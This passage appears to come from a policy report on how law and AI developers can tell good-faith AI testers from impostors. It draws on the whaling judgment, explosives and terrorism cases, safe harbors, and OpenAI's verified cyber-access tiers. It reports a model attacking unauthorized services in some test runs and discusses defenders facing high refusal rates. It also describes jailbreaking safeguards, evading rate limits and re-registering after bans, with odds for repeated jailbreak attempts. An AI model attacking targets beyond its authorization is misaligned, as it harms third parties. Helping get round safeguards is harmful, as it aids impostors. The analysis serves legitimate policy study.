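| Species | Planned catch per year | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 10 in the first two seasons, then 50 | 18 in total over seven seasons |
| Humpback | None in the first two seasons, then 50 | None |

Japan attributed the shortfall to a fire aboard its main ship and sabotage by anti-whaling activists, and said it had spared the humpbacks at the request of the whaling commission's chair. The court accepted that sabotage might explain part of the shortfall. But the minke catch had already dropped to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described, and Japan did not say how badly the fire had damaged the ship. Its failure to revise the plan was harder to excuse, because for years it claimed to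 be modeling competition among three species while killing almost none of two of them. Japan also said that smaller catches would still give useful results, which suggested that it had never needed 850 minkes.

Three further points counted against the program. JARPA II had no end date, although the commission's guidelines called for a "time frame with intermediary targets." It had killed about 3,600 minke whales, yet Japan could name only two peer-reviewed papers, one using data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither dealt with the program's stated objectives. There was also little sign of cooperation with other institutes studying the Antarctic.

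Each of these would be weak evidence by itself. Honest monitoring can go on indefinitely, papers take years, and Walløe said that international cooperation was difficult because scientists disagree about killing whales. An AI tester may have an even better reason to publish little, since a detailed report on how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. A private report to the developer or a government institute should then count as output.

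### What the dissenting judges objected to

The International Court of Justice ordered Japan to revoke the permits, but it did not find that JARPA II was commercial whaling or that Japan had lied. It found only that the evidence did not establish that the program was reasonable in relation to its objectives. According to the court's summary of their opinions, all four dissenting judges thought this was not enough.

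Judge Abraham argued that nobody can decide what a program is "for" without examining the aims of the state that runs it. In his view, denying that the program was for research meant accusing Japan of bad faith, and the law presumes good faith. Judge Yusuf also thought the court had found bad faith without saying so, and he pointed out that the treaty's Scientific Committee had reviewed the plan and later found some of the data useful. Judge Bennouna doubted that a series of concerns could amount to a violation. He thought the court had to show that the program was commercial, and he did not think it was, because nobody ran it for profit.

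Judge Owada objected to judges doing the work of scientists. Qualified researchers disagree about what good research is, and defects in a research program do not make it commercial whaling. The objection has merit, because judges applying a reasonableness test can mistake incompetence for deceit. A sincere but clumsy tester may choose a bad sample size, change plans without writing down why, and publish nothing.

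The majority partly answered this by relying heavily on Japan's own calculations and on points that experts from both sides accepted, such as the lack of a clear explanation for the minke numbers. Judge Keith, who voted with the majority, asked whether coherent scientific reasoning supported the central decisions, not whether they were correct. A judge doesn't need to be a marine biologist to check whether a number follows from the reasons given for it. This check is good enough for deciding whether a program may continue, since a clumsy researcher can come back with a better plan. It is much less suitable for a criminal trial, where poor statistics could help send someone to prison.

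Claimants may also learn what judges look for. Japan returned in 2015 with a new research program and a more carefully argued plan, and in 2019 it left the treaty and resumed commercial whaling openly. It may have learned only to write better proposals, but even if the research was still a pretext, the need to make it look reasonable had cut the number of minke whales Japan planned to kill by more than half, from 850 a year to 333.

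### Germs and explosives

A similar comparison appears in criminal law. Subsection (b) of *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), 18 U.S.C. 175, makes it a crime to knowingly possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "of a type or in a quantity" that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify under the circumstances. It lists "bona fide research" among the peaceful purposes. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with life imprisonment under subsection (a) for possession for use as a weapon.

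The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes subsection (b) as the broader prohibition. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant planned to hurt anyone, so a jury can compare what the defendant had with the explanation for having it. A study of antidotes might explain a tiny amount of a toxin but not a large jar of it. According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress did not intend its biological weapons law to restrict peaceful research. But the offense itself does not define "bona fide research" or limit it to people with a laboratory job.

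British law on explosives gives private experimenters more room. Under the Explosive Substances Act 1883, a person who has explosives in suspicious circumstances commits a crime unless he can show he had them for a "lawful object." In April 2018 police searched the Coventry home of Chez Copeland, a young autistic man who used a garden shed as a laboratory. They found roughly ten grams or less of HMTD, a high explosive that detonates easily. Copeland had become interested in bomb disposal after watching the film *The Hurt Locker*. He had set off, or tried to set off, other homemade explosives in his back garden six or seven times, and filmed the attempts. He said he wanted to experiment and educate himself.

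The trial judge ruled that this could not be a defense, so a jury would never have heard it. The UK Supreme Court disagreed by three to two in *R v Copeland* (2020). Lord Sales wrote that experimentation and self-education are lawful objects, and that a chemistry teacher or a commercial laboratory would have to rely on the same defense. He noted that a Victorian statute had already exempted people who made small quantities of explosive for chemical experiments. Copeland did not need a precise plan, although a jury could take the lack of one into account. The Independent reported that after the ruling, a judge formally cleared him of the terrorism charges he had also faced.

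Both the majority and the dissenters approved the result of an earlier case, *R v Riding* (2009), in which a man built a pipe bomb and said he was curious whether he could do it. He could have satisfied his curiosity equally well by filling the pipe with sand. Lord Sales also warned that an experiment involving obvious risk to other people or their property would suggest a partly unlawful purpose.

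Seven months later, the Court of Appeal's *Flint & Anor, R v* (2020) showed how much that warning could exclude. Anthony Holmes had called the police about a suspected burglary, and the officers who came noticed chemicals all over his house. A search turned up HMTD and another unstable explosive, TATP. A neighbor had logged nine bangs in ten days. Holmes had also written to friends about putting a charge under the car of a woman he disliked, but he called what he wrote dark humor. The trial judge told the jury that his purpose could not be lawful because he had no license.

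The Court of Appeal held that this instruction was wrong because the lack of a license is evidence about a person's purpose but does not decide it. A person can therefore be excused without official permission. Holmes still lost, because his explosions had disturbed the neighborhood and damaged another person's property. Simon Flint also lost. He said he was experimenting with rocket propellants, but he had built improvised explosive devices. He had also driven some of the explosives in a campervan while under the influence of cannabis, and that drive was not part of any experiment.

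The judges concluded that an experiment with explosives cannot qualify for the defense if it puts other people or their property at risk. *Copeland* had referred to "obvious" risk. If later courts leave out the word "obvious", few people who make high explosives at home will be able to use curiosity as a defense.

### Dangerous information and forbidden images

Copeland's terrorism charges came under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which may be the British law most relevant to AI output. It bans collecting or possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a "reasonable excuse." A tester who gets a model to write bomb-making instructions and saves the answer could fall under it.

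In *R v G and R v J* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that section 58 covers only information that by its nature would be of practical help to a terrorist, and that defendants must know what kind of information they have. Prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist purpose. G, a prisoner with schizophrenia, had collected material about explosives to provoke the staff. The court held that this could not be a reasonable excuse, although he had no plan to attack anyone. A defendant therefore needs an objectively good reason for having the information, not just an innocent motive.

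In 2019 Parliament extended the offense to viewing such material online and specified that journalism and academic research are reasonable excuses. The list is not exhaustive, so an independent AI tester can still argue that testing is a reasonable excuse. A university researcher has the advantage of a purpose that Parliament named, but the court still has to decide whether the person was really doing academic research, and a university email address does not show that.

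In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), Antony Atkins, a university lecturer in English, said that the indecent images of children on his computer were for research. The High Court accepted that research could be a "legitimate reason" for possessing them. It told judges to be skeptical and to ask whether the defendant was a genuine researcher who had no alternative to holding the images, or a person with an unhealthy interest who was using research as a pretense.

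This did not help Atkins with the images he had deliberately saved. The court held that copying an image onto a computer counts as "making" it, and the legitimate-reason defense covered possession but not making. The ruling would be even worse for someone testing an image model, and section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act* is meant to close that gap.

American courts have been stricter about these images. Larry Matthews, a radio journalist who had reported on child abuse images online, later sent and received some and said he was researching another story. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of the press, gave him no defense even if he was telling the truth. The conduct view can help testers only where the law takes a research purpose into account.

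### Five tests, applied to an invented AI evaluation

Five comparisons recur in these cases, though no court has adopted all of them as a single rule.

| Test | What the judge compares | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The dangerous step, and safer ways to answer the same question | Tissue samples from living whales; sand in the pipe bomb |
| Quantity | The amount of dangerous material, and the amount the question requires | 850 minke whales a year; "in a quantity" in 18 U.S.C. 175(b) |
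| Method | What the person did, and what the stated plan called for | Whaling targets that Japan missed for years and never revised |
| Output | What the person learned, and what the work was supposed to find out | Two papers after about 3,600 dead minke whales |
| Handling | The care the person took, and the care the material needed | Explosives in Flint's campervan |

Suppose an independent researcher named Dana wants to measure how often a new AI model can write a working exploit for a known software flaw. She chooses 100 flaws that the software's makers fixed years ago and installs the old versions on her own computers, which she disconnects from the internet. Her test's design resembles ordinary security research.

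Dana has a good argument that she needs exploits. Asking the model to explain each flaw would be safer, but it would not show whether the model could exploit one. But she does not need the exploits to steal passwords. An exploit that leaves a harmless file on the target computer proves that the break-in worked, just as filling the pipe with sand would have proved that Riding could build a pipe bomb. If she also asks for password theft, she should be able to name a question that requires it.

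Her sample size is easy to check. If she wants to know the model's success rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, she needs about this many tasks:

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 96

The 1.96 comes from the confidence level, and 0.25 is the value for a success rate of 50%, which takes the most tasks to estimate. Dana's 100 tasks are therefore reasonable. With 2,000 tasks, she would know the rate to within about 2 points, but she would also have up to 2,000 working exploits. As in the whaling case, a dishonest tester could justify almost any number of tasks by claiming to want more precision, so a judge should ask why Dana's question needs that precision.

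The number of copies matters much less with AI output than with whales or toxins, because one good exploit can do as much damage as a hundred. The "type" of material, which section 175(b) mentions, is more useful here. Exploits for flaws that almost everyone has repaired are less dangerous than a single exploit for a flaw in current software. Testing with them also answers Dana's question just as well, unless the model learned the old exploits from its training data. If she suspects it did, she may have a real reason to use newer flaws, and she should then take more care with the results.

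Dana's method should fit the aim of estimating a rate. She would give the model the same instructions for every task and record its failures as well as its successes. If she drops the other 99 tasks once the model breaks into a popular home router, and spends the next week making that exploit more reliable, she is no longer estimating a rate. She may have found something worth investigating, but she needs a new explanation for the work. Japan's failure to provide a new explanation counted heavily against it. For output, she could send the developer her success rates and keep the exploits to herself. For handling, she should leave other people's computers alone and delete the exploits when she no longer needs them to check her results.

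The GTG-1002 operators would have quickly failed the five tests. Defensive testing does not require breaking into companies that never agreed to it, and nothing suggests that the operators told the victims which weaknesses they had found. A judge could see this by looking at the whole campaign, but a model that receives one request at a time could not. The tests are therefore much better suited to deciding liability than to deciding whether to answer a question.

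They also have trouble with an impostor who does everything Dana does and then sells one exploit. The research would be necessary, well designed and useful. Only the handling of the exploit would show the other purpose, so the work would look entirely genuine if nobody saw the sale.

### Where courts disagree

Courts disagree about whether good conduct is the standard or only evidence of what the person intended. The International Court of Justice treated reasonable design as the standard and set motives aside. In an explosives case, the UK Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to argue that the defendant's stated purpose was not the real one, however sensible the experiment looked. This difference could decide the case for an impostor with a well-designed cover project. The British approach is closer to this report's definition of an impostor, but it requires a jury to judge what someone was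 thinking.

They also differ on necessity. The whaling judgment did not require lethal methods to be a last resort, whereas the court in *Atkins* expected a genuine researcher to have no alternative. The stricter rule makes sense for images whose existence harms the child in them. It would be hard on AI testers in general, because a safer but less informative test is nearly always available.

The sharpest disagreement is over curiosity, which is often the only reason an amateur can give. The two dissenting judges in *Copeland* said that "private education" does not identify what a person will do with explosives, so a court cannot tell whether the use would be lawful. The same problem arises when someone says he wanted to see what a model would do, because that explanation would fit any request. The majority in *Copeland* replied that people can have a genuine general purpose before settling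 the details, and left juries to decide whom to believe.

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. Riding's lawyer conceded that his client could not have shown a "good reason" for making a pipe bomb, had the statute required one. A "lawful object" only has to be something the law does not forbid, and curiosity is legal. A "reasonable excuse" or "legitimate reason" also has to justify the danger, and idle curiosity about bomb-making probably does not.

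American patent law has an old exception for experimental use, but it is narrow. The physicist John Madey left Duke University after a dispute and sued it for continuing to use laboratory equipment covered by his patents. Duke relied on the exception. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the exception covers only amusement, idle curiosity and strictly philosophical inquiry, so it might have protected a hobbyist using the same equipment at home. Duke's research, the court said, served the university's business, which included educating students and attracting grants and faculty, and its nonprofit status made no difference.

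Patents protect an inventor's income, so the court in *Madey* had good reason to care whether the user was running a business. The case is a poor guide for dangerous pathogens, which are usually safer with a professional. It is more useful for showing that an institution's research and its business can be the same activity. An AI company that tests its own model before selling it is doing both at once, as Duke was, and under the whaling judgment the commercial motive would not disqualify the test as research.

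Amateurs can suffer from this uncertainty even if no jury convicts them. In 2004 police found laboratory equipment and bacteria in the home of Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, New York, who made exhibits about biotechnology. Federal agents investigated him under the biological weapons law. Schools and laboratories commonly use the species of bacteria he had, and a grand jury indicted him only for mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained them. A judge dismissed the case in 2008.

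The *Copeland* majority's approach is probably the fairest for amateur AI testers. It accepts that curiosity can be a real research purpose, then judges the work as strictly as a professional's. Much would then depend on the risk to other people. A tester who asks a model to break into his own disconnected router endangers almost nobody. But if he asks for complete instructions for making a dangerous virus, others could steal and copy them even if he never means to use them, and under the rule in *Flint* his curiosity would probably not excuse him.

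## Legal protection for testers who act in good faith

Chez Copeland had to go to Britain's highest court to find out whether a jury could hear his explanation. A safe harbor lets testers know the rules before they start. A company or legislature publishes conditions and promises to protect anyone who meets them, whether they work at a university or at home. This policy follows the conduct view, since the conditions mostly describe what testers do, such as reporting what they find and leaving other people's data alone.

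### The 2024 proposal

Software companies had offered safe harbors to good-faith hackers for years, and legal scholars had proposed one for research on social media. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its published rules. The company treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, and waives any terms of service that would forbid it. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company states that the research was in good faith.

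A company can also stop a researcher without going to court by closing their account. Under the technical safe harbor, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, lets researchers appeal suspensions, and restores accounts suspended by mistake. It also promises not to treat results that might hurt its interests as a reason to restrict research.

In return, researchers have to:

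- test only the systems that the rules cover;
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would break the law;
- avoid disrupting systems, destroying data or harming other users;
- stop if they come across someone else's data, report it at once, and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues also reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some already had safe harbors, but these generally covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account. They did not cover getting a model to produce forbidden answers, which dangerous-capability testers need to try. Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to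 have a way to appeal a suspension.

Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies, out of the seven, that had suspended users during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image model reproduced copyrighted work. The team withheld most of the other cases to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot tell how common the problem was. Their evidence that fear discourages research comes from informal conversations among themselves and colleagues, a sample they admit is skewed. Still, they observe that some researchers may choose milder tests to stay out of trouble, which is worrying because the most dangerous abilities would then get the least outside attention.

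Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith. Otherwise, it could call any embarrassing test malicious. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of their proposal, although the exact scope of the protection remained unclear.

### What developers have promised since

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

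The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models, commits companies not to sue or retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. To be protected, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse other people's data, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

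Under the code, evaluators lose protection if they intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety. A tester who obtains working instructions for a pathogen might meet that description, even with good motives. The promise of protection also appears in a passage about evaluators the company has given access, so uninvited testers cannot be sure it covers them.

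In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward programs for people who report security flaws, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also promise to support researchers sued by third parties over authorized work. The protection covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so it would not have covered a test that spilled over into Hugging Face's computers.

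According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. But the guide does not name an arbitrator, and it adds that the safe harbor never applied if there is clear evidence of bad faith. A company that wants to withdraw protection from a researcher can therefore claim to have found such evidence, and the researcher may have to go to court to enforce the company's promise.

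The largest developers have mostly kept closer control. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI chooses members of its testing network through applications, commissions the testing itself, and may give some members only five to ten hours of work a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, protects testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Researchers may do only what is "minimally required" to prove the flaw exists, and must coordinate with Anthropic before publishing.

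A minimum like this makes sense for an ordinary security flaw, because one successful break-in proves the flaw exists. It fits capability testing less well. Dana's hypothetical exploit test needed about 100 tasks, so a company that applied the rule literally could accuse her of bad faith if she continued after the first success.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, support safe harbors more cautiously. They want to protect independent auditors, who usually have far less money than the companies they examine and could be sued if a critical report lowered the share price. But they worry about a "liability gap," in which a model causes harm and neither its developer nor its auditor is responsible, so they reject "blanket immunity." Testers would have to show that they had worked under disclosed rules, reported responsibly, and neither taken nor misused sensitive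 information. Like Longpre and colleagues, they would protect testers from lawsuits and also protect their accounts.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

A company's promise not to sue does not bind prosecutors. The U.S. Department of Justice has addressed this since May 2022 in *9-48.000*, the part of its manual that covers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under this policy, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research.

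The department borrowed its definition from the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office. Under this definition, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm to anyone, and use the results primarily to improve the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users. Companies have copied the definition too, including HackerOne and, with small changes and further conditions, IBM (2025).

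The policy requires both good conduct and a good purpose, so it avoids the disagreement between the whaling judgment, which set motives aside, and British explosives law, which considers them. An impostor who ran Dana's experiment perfectly and then sold an exploit would not qualify, because he would not have used the results primarily to improve security. A sincere tester who carelessly crashed a hospital's computers might not qualify either.

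The U.S. Department of Justice warned in *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* that a claim of security research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith, such as those who look for flaws in devices to extort their owners.

The policy also bars prosecutors from bringing a case under the hacking law just because someone broke the terms of service of a website open to the public. Persuading a chatbot to ignore its safeguards usually breaks those terms, but that alone should not lead to a federal hacking charge. However, if the company expressly withdraws its permission, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that the user receives and understands, the department considers any later access unauthorized.

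But defendants cannot enforce the policy against the government. If prosecutors ignored it, a defendant could complain to the prosecutors' superiors but could not use it to have a judge dismiss the charge. A later administration could withdraw it without asking Congress. It also applies only to federal prosecutors and this one law. *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (Ahn and Contarino, 2022) points out that researchers might still face civil lawsuits.

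State officials can threaten researchers as well. In 2021 Josh Renaud, a newspaper reporter in Missouri, discovered that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers. He told the state and delayed his story until it had fixed the problem, and so met nearly every condition a safe harbor would set. The governor still called him a hacker and demanded a prosecution. The county prosecutor took about four months to decide not to charge him.

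The biggest gap for AI testers comes from the word "security," because a person who gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen has found something dangerous, but not obviously a security flaw in a computer. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research," and her company had asked for clearer guidance.

### The copyright exemption

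American copyright law creates a different risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who breaks the encryption on a router's code to look for flaws could therefore be liable even without selling a copy. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, can exempt certain activities. Good-faith security research has an exemption, but that exemption provides no defense under other laws, including the hacking law.

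In the round that ended in 2024, researchers asked for a similar exemption for studying bias and other harmful behavior in AI systems. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research. Opponents included a trade group for app developers and organizations that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office had no power to change.

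The Register largely agreed with the opponents. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she recognized that the research was important but recommended against the exemption. Researchers were using models that ran on the companies' own computers, and the companies could shut them out whatever copyright law allowed. She also thought that the research probably did not violate section 1201.

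The second reason helped the researchers even though they lost. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three common techniques that the Office did not consider violations: using prompts to get around a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and evading limits on the number of requests. A company that threatened to sue under section 1201 over any of these would have a weak case. But breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security could still be illegal.

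A tester who relied only on the copyright decision could get into legal trouble. Opening a new account after a ban may be legal under section 1201, but if the company has sent a clear letter withdrawing permission, federal prosecutors would treat the new access as unauthorized. The tester would then need to persuade them that the research was in good faith.

The security exemption looks likely to be renewed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it among the exemptions that supporters asked to renew in 2026. On October 28 the Register announced that she intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. If the Librarian agrees, the security exemption will last until October 2030. The Office is also considering new exemptions, and the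 first comments are due by December 7, 2026. In 2024 it encouraged AI researchers to return if they could show that section 1201 itself was hindering their work.

### Statutes in Belgium and Portugal, and the British debate

Belgium and Portugal have gone further than the United States by writing protection for security researchers into law. A tester who meets the conditions has a legal defense and does not have to rely on prosecutors choosing not to bring charges. Neither country requires researchers to belong to an institution, and both can protect someone who tested a system without its owner's permission.

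| | Belgium (law of April 2024) | Portugal (decree-law of December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No intent to defraud or cause harm | Only to find flaws and improve security, with no gain beyond normal professional pay |
| Limits on the test | Only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm and report the flaw | Only what is necessary; no phishing, password theft, malware or attacks that overload a system |
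| Reporting | First notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours, full report within 72 | Immediate report to the owner and the national cybersecurity center |
| Afterwards | No publication without the center's consent | Confidential handling of data, and deletion within 10 days of the repair |

The Belgian deadlines help expose impostors. Someone who breaks into a system, looks around for a month and gets caught cannot plausibly claim that he was about to report it. A thief could send the first notice within 24 hours as cover, but most thieves would be unwilling to tell both the victim and the government where they had been.

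Portugal's rule on money deals with extortion more directly, though it could hurt freelancers who live on rewards from companies. Portugal's list of forbidden techniques is clear, but it rules out some realistic tests. A company that wants to know whether an AI model can fool employees with phishing emails would need consent from the organization whose employees receive them.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 was passed without a defense for research. The CyberUp Campaign, a coalition that includes security companies, wants courts to consider whether the benefits outweighed the harm, whether the act was proportionate, what the person intended, and whether they were competent. This approach would be more flexible than the Belgian rules, but testers would find it harder to predict the result. The competence test might also exclude amateurs such as Copeland.

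In a 2023 review of technology regulation for the previous government, Patrick Vallance recommended a public-interest defense. As science minister in late 2024, he opposed amendments that would have created one, partly because they might give criminals a loophole. A year later the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defense for researchers who find and report flaws, provided they met certain safeguards.

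All of these laws and proposals concern flaws in computer systems. They might cover a test of whether a model can break into a network, but they offer little protection to someone who tests a model's knowledge of poisons or biological viruses.

### State AI laws and Connecticut's definition

American states have begun to regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, but they have not protected outside testers. The project disclose.io, which promotes safe harbors for security research, examined ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of them, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, had become law by late August. None of the ten made researchers liable for anything or gave them a safe harbor.

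Still, Connecticut's law usefully defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages the integrity or availability of data or a system. If a company hires someone to attack its network with an AI model, the test is not a cyberattack under this law. A Michigan bill, by contrast, refers to any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not mention permission.

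These definitions determine which dangers developers must plan for, and they apply only to disasters. Michigan's bill sets the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than an ordinary security test would cause. disclose.io is concerned that developers will react by blocking any request that looks like hacking, because they cannot tell at the time whether it could contribute to a disaster. The project admits that this is an inference. Models also refused such requests before any of these laws existed, so the laws may at most make developers slower to loosen those restrictions.

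Connecticut's approach again requires permission, but from the system's owner instead of a government official. That works well for hacking, where there is nearly always an owner to ask, but it would not work for a biological weapon, because the danger has no owner who could consent to the test. The definition also does not forbid a developer from refusing an authorized tester or closing the tester's account. disclose.io wants every bill to add that developers need not restrict good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test.

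### Whether impostors can recite the conditions

The obvious objection to a safe harbor is that impostors can read its published conditions and claim to meet them. They can say they intended no harm, planned to report the flaw, and would have deleted the data.

Longpre and colleagues argue that claiming good faith is not enough to earn protection, because a court or company checks afterwards what the person did. Someone who broke the rules or committed a crime gets no protection, so malicious users should be no better off than before. A case involving Uber supports this. In 2016 two hackers copied data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded a six-figure payment. Uber's security chief, Sullivan, paid them $100,000 as a supposed reward, and the hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had not kept any data. Both hackers later pleaded guilty to an extortion conspiracy.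 A federal appeals court upheld Sullivan's own convictions in 2025 and rejected his argument that the agreements had retroactively authorized the hackers' access.

The reply is convincing for lawsuits and prosecutions. A legal safe harbor gives an impostor very little, since he must still produce a report, a limited test and a believable account of what happened to the results. The risk of a civil claim from an AI company would not deter someone planning a murder or a biological attack. The GTG-1002 operators probably had even less to fear from American courts, and they used their cover story to get Claude's help rather than legal protection.

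Protection for accounts is harder to defend in this way, because a company has to decide what to do while the person is still using the model. A promise not to suspend testers does not oblige the model to answer them, but it gives them more attempts. Suppose that a trick for getting around a model's safeguards works once in 100 attempts, and that each attempt is independent. Someone whom the company bans after 10 attempts has about a 10% chance of success. With 200 attempts, the chance is about 87%:

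1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A tester needs many attempts too, because 10 questions are too few to measure a 1% failure rate. When the company gives testers what they need, it also gives it to any impostor it mistakes for a tester.

Longpre and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this difficulty. A company could suspend the account first and let the user appeal to an independent reviewer. This keeps an impostor out while the reviewer looks at the evidence, but an honest tester may lose weeks of work. Alternatively, universities and nonprofit organizations could approve researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. That would be safer, but it would bring back a form of the identity checks that a safe harbor was supposed to make unnecessary.

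The better choice depends on how much damage one successful answer could do. If a model writes a convincing phishing email for an impostor, the company can close his account later and the harm will usually be limited. But if it gives him a workable plan for making a dangerous virus, he will still have the plan after the company finds that he broke the conditions.

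## The view that testers should be verified before they get access

The main argument for verifying testers before a model gives them dangerous help is that some harms cannot be undone. Judging testers' work afterwards is enough if an impostor took something he can return or pay for, but it is too late if he has started an epidemic.

Recent models have strengthened the argument in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company warned that the fallout could be "severe" if such abilities spread (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model, released in November, found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity. An attacker who learned of such flaws could exploit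 them before anyone repaired the software.

Verification can also help honest testers. A company that sees only the request "find vulnerabilities in my code," an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), must either help both the programmer and the attacker or refuse both. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were running into high refusal rates. If the company knows who is asking, it can help the programmer without helping everyone who sends the same request.

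### OpenAI's program for security work

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. Users who have not applied get the standard safeguards. OpenAI offers two tiers above that:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations only, though a few individuals have access as exceptions |
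| Intended work | Sorting flaws, analyzing malware, responding to break-ins, checking repairs | Authorized attack-style testing and controlled vulnerability research |
| Models that refuse less | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | The same models, newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a large difference between the tiers in an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Newer models may behave differently, but in August Blue access gave almost no help to a tester who needed working exploits.

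An individual applicant must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, and turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing individual members until October 1, 2026, to meet these requirements. Applicants then verify their identity with a government ID and know-your-customer screening, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers what applicants want to do and how much they could contribute to cybersecurity.

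The key holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device, so a thief who steals a member's password still can't sign in. The key also makes access harder to sell, because the buyer needs either the key itself or the member's cooperation. But signing in with the key doesn't prove who is using it or for what purpose.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organizations. They fill in a form, and the verification company Persona checks the business. OpenAI then decides which tier suits them, and an administrator turns on access for particular employees or projects. Organizations in the Red tier must use single sign-on, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved internet addresses.

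The same guide suggests that new customers test their access by asking the model for a working demonstration of a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. If they lack the right access, the model may refuse and offer a defensive check instead.

Members may not pass their access on to customers, and may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. However, the company can't easily check a claim of permission. Riley reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets its user has authorized, and tested it by surrounding a difficult task with other services that were easy to hack. The model attacked one of those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, and never did so when it also had safety instructions. This should help prevent another accident like the Hugging Face break-in. It offers less protection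 against an impostor, who can name a victim's network as an authorized target.

OpenAI therefore keeps monitoring members after approving them. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes automated detection of suspicious requests, followed by checks against intelligence about known attackers. If OpenAI finds abuse, it can lower a member's usage limits, require a new sign-in, move the member to a lower tier or remove access.

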